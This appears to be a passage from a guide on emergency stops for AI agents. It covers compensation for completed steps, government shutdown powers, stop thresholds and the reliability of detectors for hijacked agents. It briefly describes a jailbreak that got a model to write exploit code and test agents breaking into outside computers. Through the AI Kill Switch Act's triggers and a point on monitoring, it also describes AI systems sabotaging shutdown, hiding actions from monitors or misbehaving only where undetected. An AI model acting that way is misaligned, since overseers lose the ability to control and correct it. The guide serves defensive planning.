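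Suppose the wholesaler's agent arranges the delivery of an oven to a restaurant.

| Step | Compensating step |
|---|---|
| 1. Reserve the oven with the manufacturer | Release the reservation |
| 2. Pay a £900 deposit | Ask for a refund |
| 3. Book a lorry | Cancel the booking, perhaps for a fee |
| 4. Email the restaurant a delivery date | Send a correction |

If no lorry is available at step 3, the program compensates for the completed steps in reverse order, asking for the deposit back and then releasing the oven. Later steps often depend on earlier ones, and the manufacturer may not refund a deposit on a reservation it can no longer find. Steps that are hard to offset should come as late as possible. The email to the restaurant is last because the staff may close the kitchen for the day as soon as they read it.

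After an emergency stop, the people cleaning up need a reliable record of which steps took place. The program should log each step before sending the request, then log the result. If the agent stops between the two, a payment, for example, will appear in the log without a result, and someone will know to ask the bank whether it went through. The program should also give each compensating step, such as a refund, a unique reference number that the other side checks. Otherwise, retrying after a lost reply could refund the same customer twice.

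Someone other than the agent should carry out the compensating steps, because an agent that paid the wrong people may also choose the wrong people to ask for refunds. The steps need their own caps, because a faulty refund program can do as much damage as the original fault.

Even a well-tested compensating step can't stop other people from seeing, and possibly acting on, a wrong price or delivery date before the correction arrives. Compensation can also be slow manual work. While PocketOS's data was missing, Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, as people arrived to collect cars.

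Recovery is often incomplete when it depends on other people. Balancer and its allies saved about $28 million, a little over a fifth of what the attackers drained. Some of that came from outsiders who exploited the same weakness to take money before the thieves could, then returned it. Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, explain that Balancer had agreed in advance that rescuers would return everything and receive a separate reward of 10%, up to $1 million per rescue. The wholesaler can prepare on a smaller scale by asking its bank now how to recall a payment, what information the bank will need, and who answers the phone at night.

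## When a government orders the stop

When a government orders a stop, the order goes to a person or company, which has to carry it out with whatever controls it already has. Most of the recent powers and proposals concern the firms that develop or host large models. A deployer may therefore find out about a stop only when the model behind its agent no longer responds.

### The directive of June 2026

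On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, the company received an export-control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

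The government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used prompts that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic went further than the order required and withdrew both models from everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

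The concern was one technique, but the order covered all foreign nationals, whatever they used the models for, and the withdrawal covered Americans too. The choice of legal tool may explain why the order was based on nationality. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even when it happens inside the country. But a company that sells online can't easily tell which users are foreign nationals. A French engineer who lives in Ohio has an American address, bank card and internet connection. Business accounts are harder still, because one account may serve a thousand employees, or an agent that works for all of them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recommends that AI developers and their customers consider whether they need controls for establishing users' nationality.

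Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, but Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's letter did not mention the restrictions on Fable 5. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. General access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

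By then Anthropic had trained a narrower control, a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests). Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. If it had existed on 12 June, the government could have asked Anthropic to switch it on and left the rest of the service alone.

Whether the danger justified any stop is disputed. Anthropic says that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion. It also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

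Services that depended on Fable 5 lost it without warning. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reports that Vercel, which passes its customers' requests to many models, suspended Fable 5 for all customers and did not know if or when it would return. If the wholesaler's agent had been running on Fable 5 and was partway through its price changes that evening, the shop would have opened on Saturday with the price list only partly updated, even though nobody at the firm had decided to stop the agent.

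Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a program set to try another model when the first one fails would have kept running. If the government had wanted to stop that particular agent, it would have failed, because the program would still have had its credentials and another model to use.

### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

On 23 July, nearly six weeks after the directive, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a bill in the US House of Representatives to create an emergency power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the sponsors' draft of 13 July, would give this power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

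An AI system would be covered if developing it took more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. A company would be covered if it

- operates such a system, or a system that incorporates one,
- offers it to others, for example through a hosted service, and
- together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The wholesaler is far too small to be covered, so the duties would fall on the firm that supplies its model.

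The revenue test counts only the previous year's revenue, so a company that starts selling its first model in January would not meet it that year, however dangerous the model. On a strict reading, an established company's new model might also fall outside the bill for a time, because the test concerns revenue "from such technology" and a new model earned none the year before. The Secretary could close this gap when updating the definitions, which the bill would require within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

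### What would trigger an order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of these had occurred:

- the AI system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- its unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage
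- it concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The bill's examples of the last trigger include changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Only the trigger for deaths and damage sets a minimum amount of harm. Read literally, the bill's phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended" could describe the assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, if it ran on a covered model. A federal order in such a case is unlikely, and the bill requires any order to be proportionate, but the wording leaves much to the Secretary's judgement.

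The triggers are narrow in another respect, because all of them exclude anything that happens during structured testing. The July attack on Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that one of the models involved was unreleased, whereas the bill covers systems that a company offers to others. Anadolu Agency likewise concludes that the incident helped prompt the bill but might not have met its triggers. One could argue that the test ended when the agents broke into somebody else's computers, but a company facing an order would argue that it was still under way.

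### What the company would have to do

Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated approach based on how severe and immediate the risk is. The steps include slowing the model down, disabling one capability, suspending the model, shutting it down, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The draft obliges the Secretary only to consider these steps, although some press accounts describe them as firm requirements.

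In an emergency, the Secretary would issue the order and the company would carry it out. Anadolu Agency points out that Homeland Security would not get its own access to the company's servers. The company would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify operators and users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. Officials would then check the confirmation by audit, inspection or other means. This resembles the independent check Lu proposes, but it covers the company's systems, not its customers'.

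The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. A company that used its full 48 hours could therefore wait until a week after the order to learn the outcome. It would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The draft sets no date on which an order expires and no procedure for restarting the system.

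Refusing an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the revenue test would lose its entire $500 million in revenue in 25 days, so few companies could afford to ignore an order.

### Progress in Congress

Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, the bill lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will then be better placed to promote it, since House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

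Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI kill switch bill has also stalled. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in mid-September that neither his bill nor two other AI bills had a timetable for a vote. A few days later, the Senate blocked Kennedy's attempt to speed his bill up, according to Mark (2026), in *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*.

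Democrats will control Congress from January, but the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts a difficult fight for them, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. The accord that he and several technology executives signed in September is voluntary and mostly concerns auditing. For now, an American planner should treat the bill as a proposal and remember that the government still has the export-control power it used in June.

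### Shutting down data centres in Britain

In Britain, members of both Houses of Parliament tried to add "last-resort powers" to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which extends existing cybersecurity rules to data centres and other firms. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the Commons version, with cross-party support. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems they use or deploy.

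The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that

- someone or something had compromised a relevant network or information system,
- an AI system had caused the compromise or contributed to it, with or without a human directing it, and
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

This threshold is higher than the American bill's in that an AI system that merely hid something from its monitors would not meet it. But it is also lower, because the minister could act on a reasonable likelihood of catastrophe without waiting for deaths or losses.

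Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar clause in the House of Lords. His version, listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), differs in covering AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, and in placing duties on the companies that provide them as well as on data-centre operators. The duties on providers matter when a British company uses a model that runs in Virginia. Shutting down every data centre in Britain would not stop that model, but an order to its provider might, if the provider obeyed.

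Both versions require more preparation than the American draft. Operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister, hold regular emergency exercises, and complete a review before restarting. In the Lords version, failing to meet these requirements could bring up to two years in prison. Neither version expressly makes it an offence to refuse the shutdown direction itself, but the regulations could let officials close premises and turn systems off if they reasonably believed that someone was breaking the requirements or about to. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of a direction. After officials intervened, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation.

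Both clauses provide that a minister "may" make regulations. Even if Parliament had adopted either one, no shutdown power would have existed until a minister made those regulations.

The Commons passed the bill at third reading without a vote, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records. Sobel's clause had presumably failed, since Lord Clement-Jones would otherwise have had little need to table his. The government resisted the Lords clause, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. On 19 October the government tabled its own AI clause. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its aim as understanding how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and preventing repeats.

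*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical commentary, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. These powers would not by themselves stop a system quickly. The Lords were due to debate the clause on 26 October, at the last stage for substantial changes. A British planner should check the final wording of the act and any regulations under it before relying on a government shutdown.

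### Stop provisions in the EU and South Korea

The EU's AI Act is already law, although parts of it do not apply yet. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in the "stop" button mentioned earlier for the people who oversee the system. High-risk systems include some that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or help run the supply of water or electricity. The wholesaler's agent, which pays suppliers and edits prices, would probably not count as high-risk.

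Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. It must also inform the provider or distributor, and the national authority, without undue delay. No official has to order the suspension, so a firm covered by this article should name the person who decides on it. Article 26(5) and the stop-button requirement will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

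Article 93 concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind most agents. The European Commission can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU, the Commission can also request measures to reduce that risk. It may begin with a structured dialogue and can turn any commitments the provider offers into binding ones. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers to remove a model from the European market, but evaluation and dialogue are too slow to stop an agent that is emptying an account at $10,000 a minute.

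South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies that offer high-impact AI, in fields such as health care and energy, to have people manage and supervise it. That supervision would normally include a means of emergency shutdown. The science ministry can also investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. A large company can easily afford that, so the order's force depends mostly on the company's reputation and its relationship with the ministry.

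### What each order would leave in place

None of these provisions gives the authorities a ready way to repair changes an agent has already made in someone else's system. The table shows how much each provision would cover.

| Provision | Position in December 2026 | Who has to act | What it can stop | Changes already made in outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 directive | Lifted on 30 June | Anthropic | Access to two models | Remain |
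| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed; in committee in late November | Large AI companies | A model, an account or a pattern of use | Remain |
| UK shutdown amendments | Proposed; the government resisted the Lords version | Data-centre operators and, in the Lords version, AI providers | A data centre or a widely used AI system | Jobs in that data centre halt; changes elsewhere remain |
| EU Article 14(4)(e) | Not yet applicable | Provider builds the stop; deployer's staff use it | One high-risk system | Unclear, because the act does not define "safe state" |
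| EU Article 26(5) | Not yet applicable | Deployer | The deployer's own use of a high-risk system | Remain |
| EU Article 93 | In force | Provider of a general-purpose model | A model's availability in the EU | Remain |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | AI company | A violation of the act | Remain, unless correcting the violation includes them |

If the government had ordered the wholesaler's model provider to stop at 11:21 on that Tuesday, the payment, the cloud job and the forwarding rule would all have continued. The British power could have ended the cloud job, but only by shutting down the building where it ran and stopping every other customer's work there. A compromised invoice folder would also have fallen far short of the catastrophic risk required.

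To stop the payment, an authority would have to direct its order to the bank. Courts can already freeze accounts, and financial regulators have powers over banks, but these powers come from other laws and are held by other officials. An emergency that spreads across a bank, a cloud provider and a mail service could therefore require orders from several authorities. The deployer can usually cancel its own payment before any of them could act.

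### The dispute over government powers

Supporters argue that governments should settle who can order a stop, and how, before they need one. Lieu wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process". In Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that is out of control.

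The June directive supports this argument because it shows what a government may do when it sees an emergency and has no suitable power. The government used export law, which led to a worldwide withdrawal. Even Anthropic, which objected to the order, said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have changed what happened in June. Amazon had reported that people got around a model's safeguards. The model had not resisted a shutdown or pursued a goal of its own, and nobody had reported deaths or large losses, so the government could not easily have used the bill's new power. The bill also would not have prevented the government from using the power it already had. Supporters can fairly answer that the technical requirements would help under any law. A company that can suspend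 one pattern of use can offer the government that option instead of withdrawing a whole model, although the government would still have to accept.

Critics also fear that officials could misuse a shutdown power, for instance to punish a company that had fallen out of favour. The American bill offers some protection, since an order must be proportionate, the Secretary must report it to Congress, and a court can review it. But the Secretary both decides whether an incident has occurred and hears the first appeal, and the order stays in force in the meantime. Because the order has no end date, a mistaken or malicious one could do most of its damage before a court rules. Having orders lapse after a week unless the Secretary renews them with reasons would reduce this risk, but it could leave a gap if the Secretary missed the deadline while the danger continued.

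A law with "kill switch" in its title may also make people feel safer than they are. A developer that has published a model's weights can't stop the copies that other people run on their own machines. Reliance on foreign models is a further problem, and Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reports the objection that British firms also need to depend less on foreign technology. A shutdown power that doesn't cover everything could still be valuable in a disaster if it stops the most widely used models. The false assurance is harmful when a deployer reads about the law and puts off its own plan.

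For a deployer, the most concerning objection is that a stop could disrupt dependent services. Mondaq warns that an outage at a data centre serving banks or large cloud companies would have effects far beyond the site. A hospital's appointment system, for example, might share a building with the AI system that a minister wants to stop. The graduated steps in the American bill partly address this objection, since slowing a model or returning to an earlier version does less damage than shutting it down. But the bill does not require advance warning, and the company has to notify users only as far as is practicable.

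The deployer should therefore decide beforehand what its agent's program does when a model is withdrawn. Harmless work, such as drafting replies to customers, can move to another model automatically. Payments, deletions and anything half finished should wait until a person has found out why the model was withdrawn, because the reason may apply to the agent's own work.

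## Weighing an outage against the harm it prevents

When no government orders a stop, the deployer has to decide, possibly within minutes, whether a suspected danger justifies an outage. It can prepare by calculating, for each deployment, how likely the danger must be to justify stopping.

### How sure a firm needs to be

The calculation uses five estimates:

- p, the chance that the danger is real
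- r, the chance that the stop works
- L, the harm that a working stop would avert
- C, the cost of the outage
- S, the expected harm from the act of stopping.

If the firm does nothing, its expected loss is p × L. If it stops, it loses C + S. It also still suffers the harm when the danger is real and the stop fails, which adds p × (1 − r) × L. Stopping is therefore better on average when

C + S + p × (1 − r) × L < p × L

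which simplifies to

p × r × L > C + S

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the lowest value of p that justifies a stop:

threshold = (C + S) / (r × L)

The value of r depends on whether the stop averts the harm, not on whether the agent's program ends. Ending the program could not prevent the wholesaler's Friday payment, so its r was zero and no level of suspicion would have made it useful. Cancelling the payment at the bank had a high r and caused little disruption.

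L covers only the harm that a stop could still prevent. A cap on the agent's spending lowers L, so a firm with tight caps can wait until it is more certain that something is wrong before it stops the system.

### Three deployments

The table applies the rule to three invented deployments. In each one, the stop has a 90% chance of working.

| Agent's work | L | C | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
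| Sending marketing mail | $200,000 | $2,000 | $0 | 1.1% |
| Paying suppliers | $5 million | $150,000 | $0 | 3.3% |
| Controlling a plant's cooling, abrupt stop | $20 million | $1 million | $6 million | 39% |
| Controlling a plant's cooling, sequenced stop | $20 million | $1 million | $0.5 million | 8.3% |

The first two thresholds are lower than many people would expect. A manager who halts payments only when fraud is more likely than not is using a threshold of 50%, about fifteen times the right one. Most stops ordered at the right threshold will prove unnecessary, and the firm should tell its staff so in advance. Otherwise, someone who has ordered three false stops in a row may hesitate to order a fourth.

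At the plant, the $6 million could represent a 30% chance that an abrupt stop causes a $20 million accident. A sequenced stop that cut the chance to 2.5% would reduce S to $0.5 million, so the plant could act on much weaker evidence. A sequenced stop takes longer and may therefore avert less of the harm, but if r fell from 0.9 to 0.7, the threshold would rise only to 10.7%.

These figures are rough, so the payments firm should check which ones most affect its threshold. If fraud could cost it only $1 million, the threshold would rise from 3.3% to 17%. An error of $10,000 in the outage cost would hardly change the threshold.

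### Stopping part of the system

A full stop can pass the test above and still be the wrong choice, because the test compares it only with doing nothing. Suppose the payments firm could instead hold only payments to new or recently changed bank accounts. This partial stop costs $10,000 and prevents the harm 70% of the time, so its threshold is $10,000 / (0.7 × $5 million), or 0.29%.

The full stop averts the harm in a further 20% of cases but costs $140,000 more. The extra cost is worth paying only when p is above $140,000 / (0.2 × $5 million), which is 14%. The firm should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.29%, hold the risky payments when it is between 0.29% and 14%, and stop all payments when it is above 14%. At a 5% chance of fraud, the full stop would save $75,000 on average and the partial stop $165,000.

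This comparison assumes that an operator or gateway can refuse some actions and allow others. If the only control suspends the whole account, the 3.3% threshold applies.

### Waiting for evidence

Checking before a stop can prevent a false one, but harm may continue during the check. Suppose a suspected fraud would take the $5 million at a steady $10,000 a minute, and a half-hour phone call to a supplier would show whether it is real. If it is, waiting adds $270,000 to the expected loss, because an immediate stop would have a 90% chance of saving the $300,000 taken during the call. If it isn't, the call avoids the $150,000 outage.

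The firm does better to call first if p is below about 36%, and to stop first and call afterwards if p is higher. If the call takes only five minutes, the threshold rises to 77%. Waiting gains nothing if the agent can do all its damage in seconds, as PocketOS's agent did.

The firm can often hold the doubtful payments during the call, so waiting adds almost no harm. The wholesaler's £18,000 payment needs no hold, because the money will not move before Friday. The office can phone the supplier, using a number from an old invoice rather than from the suspicious email, as long as it leaves time to cancel before the bank's cutoff. The public folder, however, exposes more customers every minute, so the office should close it before asking any questions.

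The plan should also give each check a time limit and specify what happens if nobody answers. Without a limit, staff can keep looking for more evidence until it is too late to prevent the harm.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

C and S should include losses to customers, suppliers and anyone else who depends on the system. Suppose stopping the payments agent also costs suppliers $600,000 because their own bills fall due. That raises total costs to $750,000 and the threshold from 3.3% to 17%.

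L should also include losses to people outside the firm. If fraudsters take $5 million and customers bear $4.5 million of it, a firm that counts only its own losses will calculate a threshold of 33% and keep running in many cases where stopping would be better overall. A firm can also stop when it would be better overall to keep running, as when data centres protected their own computers by leaving the grid at a moment that endangered it.

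A stop can keep harming outsiders after it ends. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil-well blowout, the US government halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. A court blocked the order, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then issued a second order to the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez cites an estimate that the region lost roughly 60,000 jobs and that deepwater permits fell by about 71%. The oil spill also hurt the region, so it is hard to say how much of this the halt caused. But a planner who counts only the production lost during the outage will probably underestimate C.

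The deployer often can't estimate these losses alone. It should ask the operator who else depends on the system, and estimate the losses as a range if the answer is vague.

### Where averages mislead

The rule works best for losses that a firm could survive several times. For catastrophic or irreversible harm, it can give an exact but untrustworthy answer.

The chance of an unprecedented event is largely a guess. Suppose an agent could cause $10 billion of damage, and a stop that would prevent it costs $1 million. If the rule is to stop whenever the expected damage exceeds the cost of stopping, the threshold is a one in 10,000 chance of that damage. The rule would recommend a stop at one in 9,000 but not at one in 90,000, and no one can reliably tell those chances apart when nothing similar has happened before.

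A clean record may not help either. Perez points out that a more capable system may be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would detect, and may misbehave only in ways they would miss. Fewer recorded incidents could then mean that incidents have become harder to detect.

Using averages also makes sense only if the firm survives long enough for its losses to average out. A payments firm whose threshold is above 3% follows the rule by ignoring every alarm with a 3% chance of being real, but after twenty such alarms, there is a 46% chance that at least one was real. A $5 million loss that a large bank can absorb is too much for a firm with $3 million in reserves. The smaller firm should use a lower threshold or, better, reduce the amount the agent can lose.

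Another problem with the rule is that it would allow any number of deaths if the outage cost enough. Safety regulators commonly set a limit on the risk of death first and consider cost only below that limit. A deployer can do the same by listing harms it will not trade against lost revenue and triggering the stop whenever a preset condition suggests one of them.

"If in doubt, stop" is a reasonable rule when the firm can easily restart the system and can't undo the harm. It fails at the chemical plant, where an abrupt stop could also kill people. There the planner should compare the chance of deaths with and without the stop, and consider money only if the two chances are close.

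### How often an alarm is right

To use a threshold, the firm needs to know what an alarm implies about p. Suppose one of the agent's runs in 10,000 is harmful, where a run is one task from start to finish. A detector catches 95% of harmful runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs:

- 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 95 of them
- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

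Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are correct. This is below the 1.1% threshold for marketing mail, so the firm should not stop even its newsletters on this alarm alone. If it stopped them at every alarm, the outages would cost $20.2 million and avert $17.1 million of harm.

The same detector would look excellent in a typical test. If half the test runs were harmful, 99% of its alarms would be right. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of detectors for agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

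They then tested several detectors themselves. One ranked a hijacked session above a harmless one about 88% of the time. When they assumed that 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. The share of correct alerts ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks. If only one session in 10,000 were hijacked, the share would be about 0.04%.

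A detector may also work only in the setting that produced its training data. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one collection of agent sessions and tested them on another, where none did better than chance. AlignmentCheck, a monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's goal, ranked the sessions in the second collection much better. But when running on an openly available model, only 9.6% of its alerts would be correct at a 2% attack rate. A deployer therefore needs to test a detector on its own agent's work. The researchers also scored each session only after it had ended, so their results don't show whether an alarm would come early enough for a stop to help.

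The deployer may not know how often its agent causes harm, in which case it has to plan for a range of possible rates. If none of the first 10,000 runs was harmful, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 10,000. At that rate, 2.8% of the example detector's alarms would be right, which is enough to justify stopping marketing mail but not payments.

### Counting alarms per run

Suppliers may quote a false-alarm rate for each action, while a stop usually ends a whole run. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to catch agents about to leak information. Of the tool calls it flagged, 24% were real leaks. Its threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of calls, but it flagged at least one call in 59% of episodes (the figure would have been about 69% if the flags had been independent), so stopping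 the agent at every flag would have interrupted most of its work.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses a more suitable measure, the chance that a monitor raises an alarm at any point in a safe sequence. It likewise defines the risk of a missed detection as the chance that an unsafe sequence passes without an alarm. A buyer should ask for both figures, measured over runs as long as its own agent's.

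A monitor also has to recognise harm that builds up gradually. Perez describes an assistant that drifts from its task through steps that each seem reasonable, and cites a laboratory study in which a simple monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. That would leave time for a stop, but a planner can't work out from the detection rate alone how often the monitor's alarms are correct.

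### Requiring two detectors to agree

Adding a second detector can make an alarm much more likely to be right. Suppose the firm adds one with the same error rates and stops only when both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, both flag a harmful run 90.25% of the time (95% of 95%) and a harmless run only 0.01% of the time. In a million runs, this gives about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones, so 47% of alarms are right. But misses rise from 5% to 9.75%, because a harmful run now continues if either detector misses it.

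The payments firm can avoid most of that drawback by responding differently to one alarm than to two. One alarm means a 0.94% chance of harm, which justifies holding the risky payments but not a full stop. When both detectors raise an alarm, the chance is 47%, which justifies stopping everything. The partial stop is still triggered in at least 95% of harmful runs.

At the plant, 47% is enough to justify even the abrupt stop, but the margin over 39% is small and the estimates are rough, so an engineer should use the sequenced stop if there is time.

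With three detectors, the firm can act when at least two flag a run. It would then miss only 0.7% of harmful runs, and 25% of its alarms would be correct. A third detector can reduce misses while keeping alarms far more reliable than a single detector's.

### Missed and false trips in the process industry

Chemical and oil plants have long used this kind of voting in their automatic shutdown systems. Engineers call an automatic shutdown a trip, and a "two-of-three" system trips when at least two of its three sensors signal for a shutdown. False and missed trips correspond to false and missed stops.

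Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives general formulas from which those in the table follow. The symbols here are simpler than Ye's:

- d is how often per year a sensor develops a hidden fault that would keep it silent in an emergency
- T is the time in years between tests that reveal such faults
- s is how often per year a sensor falsely calls for a trip
- R is the average time in years to repair a sensor after a false call
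- β is the share of faults that affect all the sensors at once.

| Votes needed | Chance of missing a real emergency | False trips per year |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | dT/2 | s |
| One of two | [(1 − β)dT]²/3 + βdT/2 | 2s |
| Two of two | dT | 2[(1 − β)s]²R + βs |
| Two of three | [(1 − β)dT]² + βdT/2 | 6[(1 − β)s]²R + βs |

A hidden fault in a single sensor begins, on average, halfway between tests, so the chance that the sensor is faulty when an emergency comes is dT/2. A one-of-two system misses an emergency only if both sensors are faulty, but a false alarm from either one trips it. A two-of-two system misses an emergency if either sensor is faulty, so it is twice as likely to miss one as a single sensor is.

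The two-of-two system trips falsely when one sensor makes a false call and the other does too before someone repairs the first. Either sensor can be first, which gives the 2 in the formula. With three sensors, any of the three can be first and either of the others second, which gives the 6.

exida, a company that specialises in functional safety, gives the same formula for missed trips with one-of-two voting. Its two-of-two formula is (1 − β)dT + βdT/2, which is slightly lower than Ye's when sensors share causes of failure, because a fault that disables both sensors at once counts only once. With β at 10%, the difference is 5%.

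The table below uses invented but plausible values. Each sensor develops a hidden fault once in 50 years and makes a false call once in 10 years. Staff test the sensors once a year and take three days to repair a sensor after a false call.

| Votes needed | Missed emergencies, no shared causes | Missed emergencies, 10% shared | False trips, no shared causes | False trips, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
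| One of one | 1.0% | 1.0% | Every 10 years | Every 10 years |
| One of two | 0.013% | 0.11% | Every 5 years | Every 5 years |
| Two of two | 2.0% | 2.0% | Every 6,100 years | Every 99 years |
| Two of three | 0.04% | 0.13% | Every 2,000 years | Every 96 years |

Two-of-three voting does well on both measures, but faults with a shared cause greatly reduce the benefit. Without such faults, a two-of-three system would trip falsely once in about 2,000 years. If one fault in ten affects every sensor, perhaps because the same technician miscalibrated them all, the system trips falsely once in 96 years. *Spurious activation and operational integrity evaluation of redundant safety instrumented systems* also finds that shared causes account for most false trips in sensors and in the controllers that count the votes.

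*Safety Instrumented Systems*, a textbook, notes that formulas like these assume that repairs take far less time than the average gap between failures. They also assume that staff notice a false call from a single sensor, for example through an alarm that sounds when sensors disagree. If nobody notices, the false call can persist for months in a two-of-two system, and a false call from the other sensor would then trigger a stop.

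Unlike sensors, which can break and stay broken, detectors for AI agents mostly make mistakes on individual runs. The sensor figures therefore don't apply to them, but the effect of shared causes does. Suppose 10% of each AI detector's false alarms come from something that also triggers a false alarm in the other, such as an unusual but harmless log format. When both detectors raise an alarm, the chance that they are right would fall from 47% to about 7.7%. That is too low for the payments firm to prefer the full stop, or for the plant to use even its sequenced stop.

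Two monitors that are built on the same model or read the same log are likely to err for many of the same reasons. If they read the same log, an agent that can alter it could keep both from raising an alarm. A better second signal comes from a source the agent can't edit, such as the bank's own list of payments.

False trips also reduce safety. According to Ye, operators who lose trust in a system may bypass it, and every restart gives people another chance to make a mistake. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for automatic shutdown systems, requires each shutdown's design to state the highest acceptable rate of false trips. A deployer should set a similar limit for each of its stops.

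### Alarms misread at La Porte

Even a correct alarm fails if the person who receives it explains it away. The DuPont plant at La Porte used methyl mercaptan to make insecticide. People can smell the gas at two parts per billion, far below a dangerous level, and staff had grown used to the smell. In November 2014 a pipe carrying the chemical froze. Workers opened valves to a waste-gas pipe to relieve the pressure, then warmed the frozen pipe with hot water. The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019), describes what followed.

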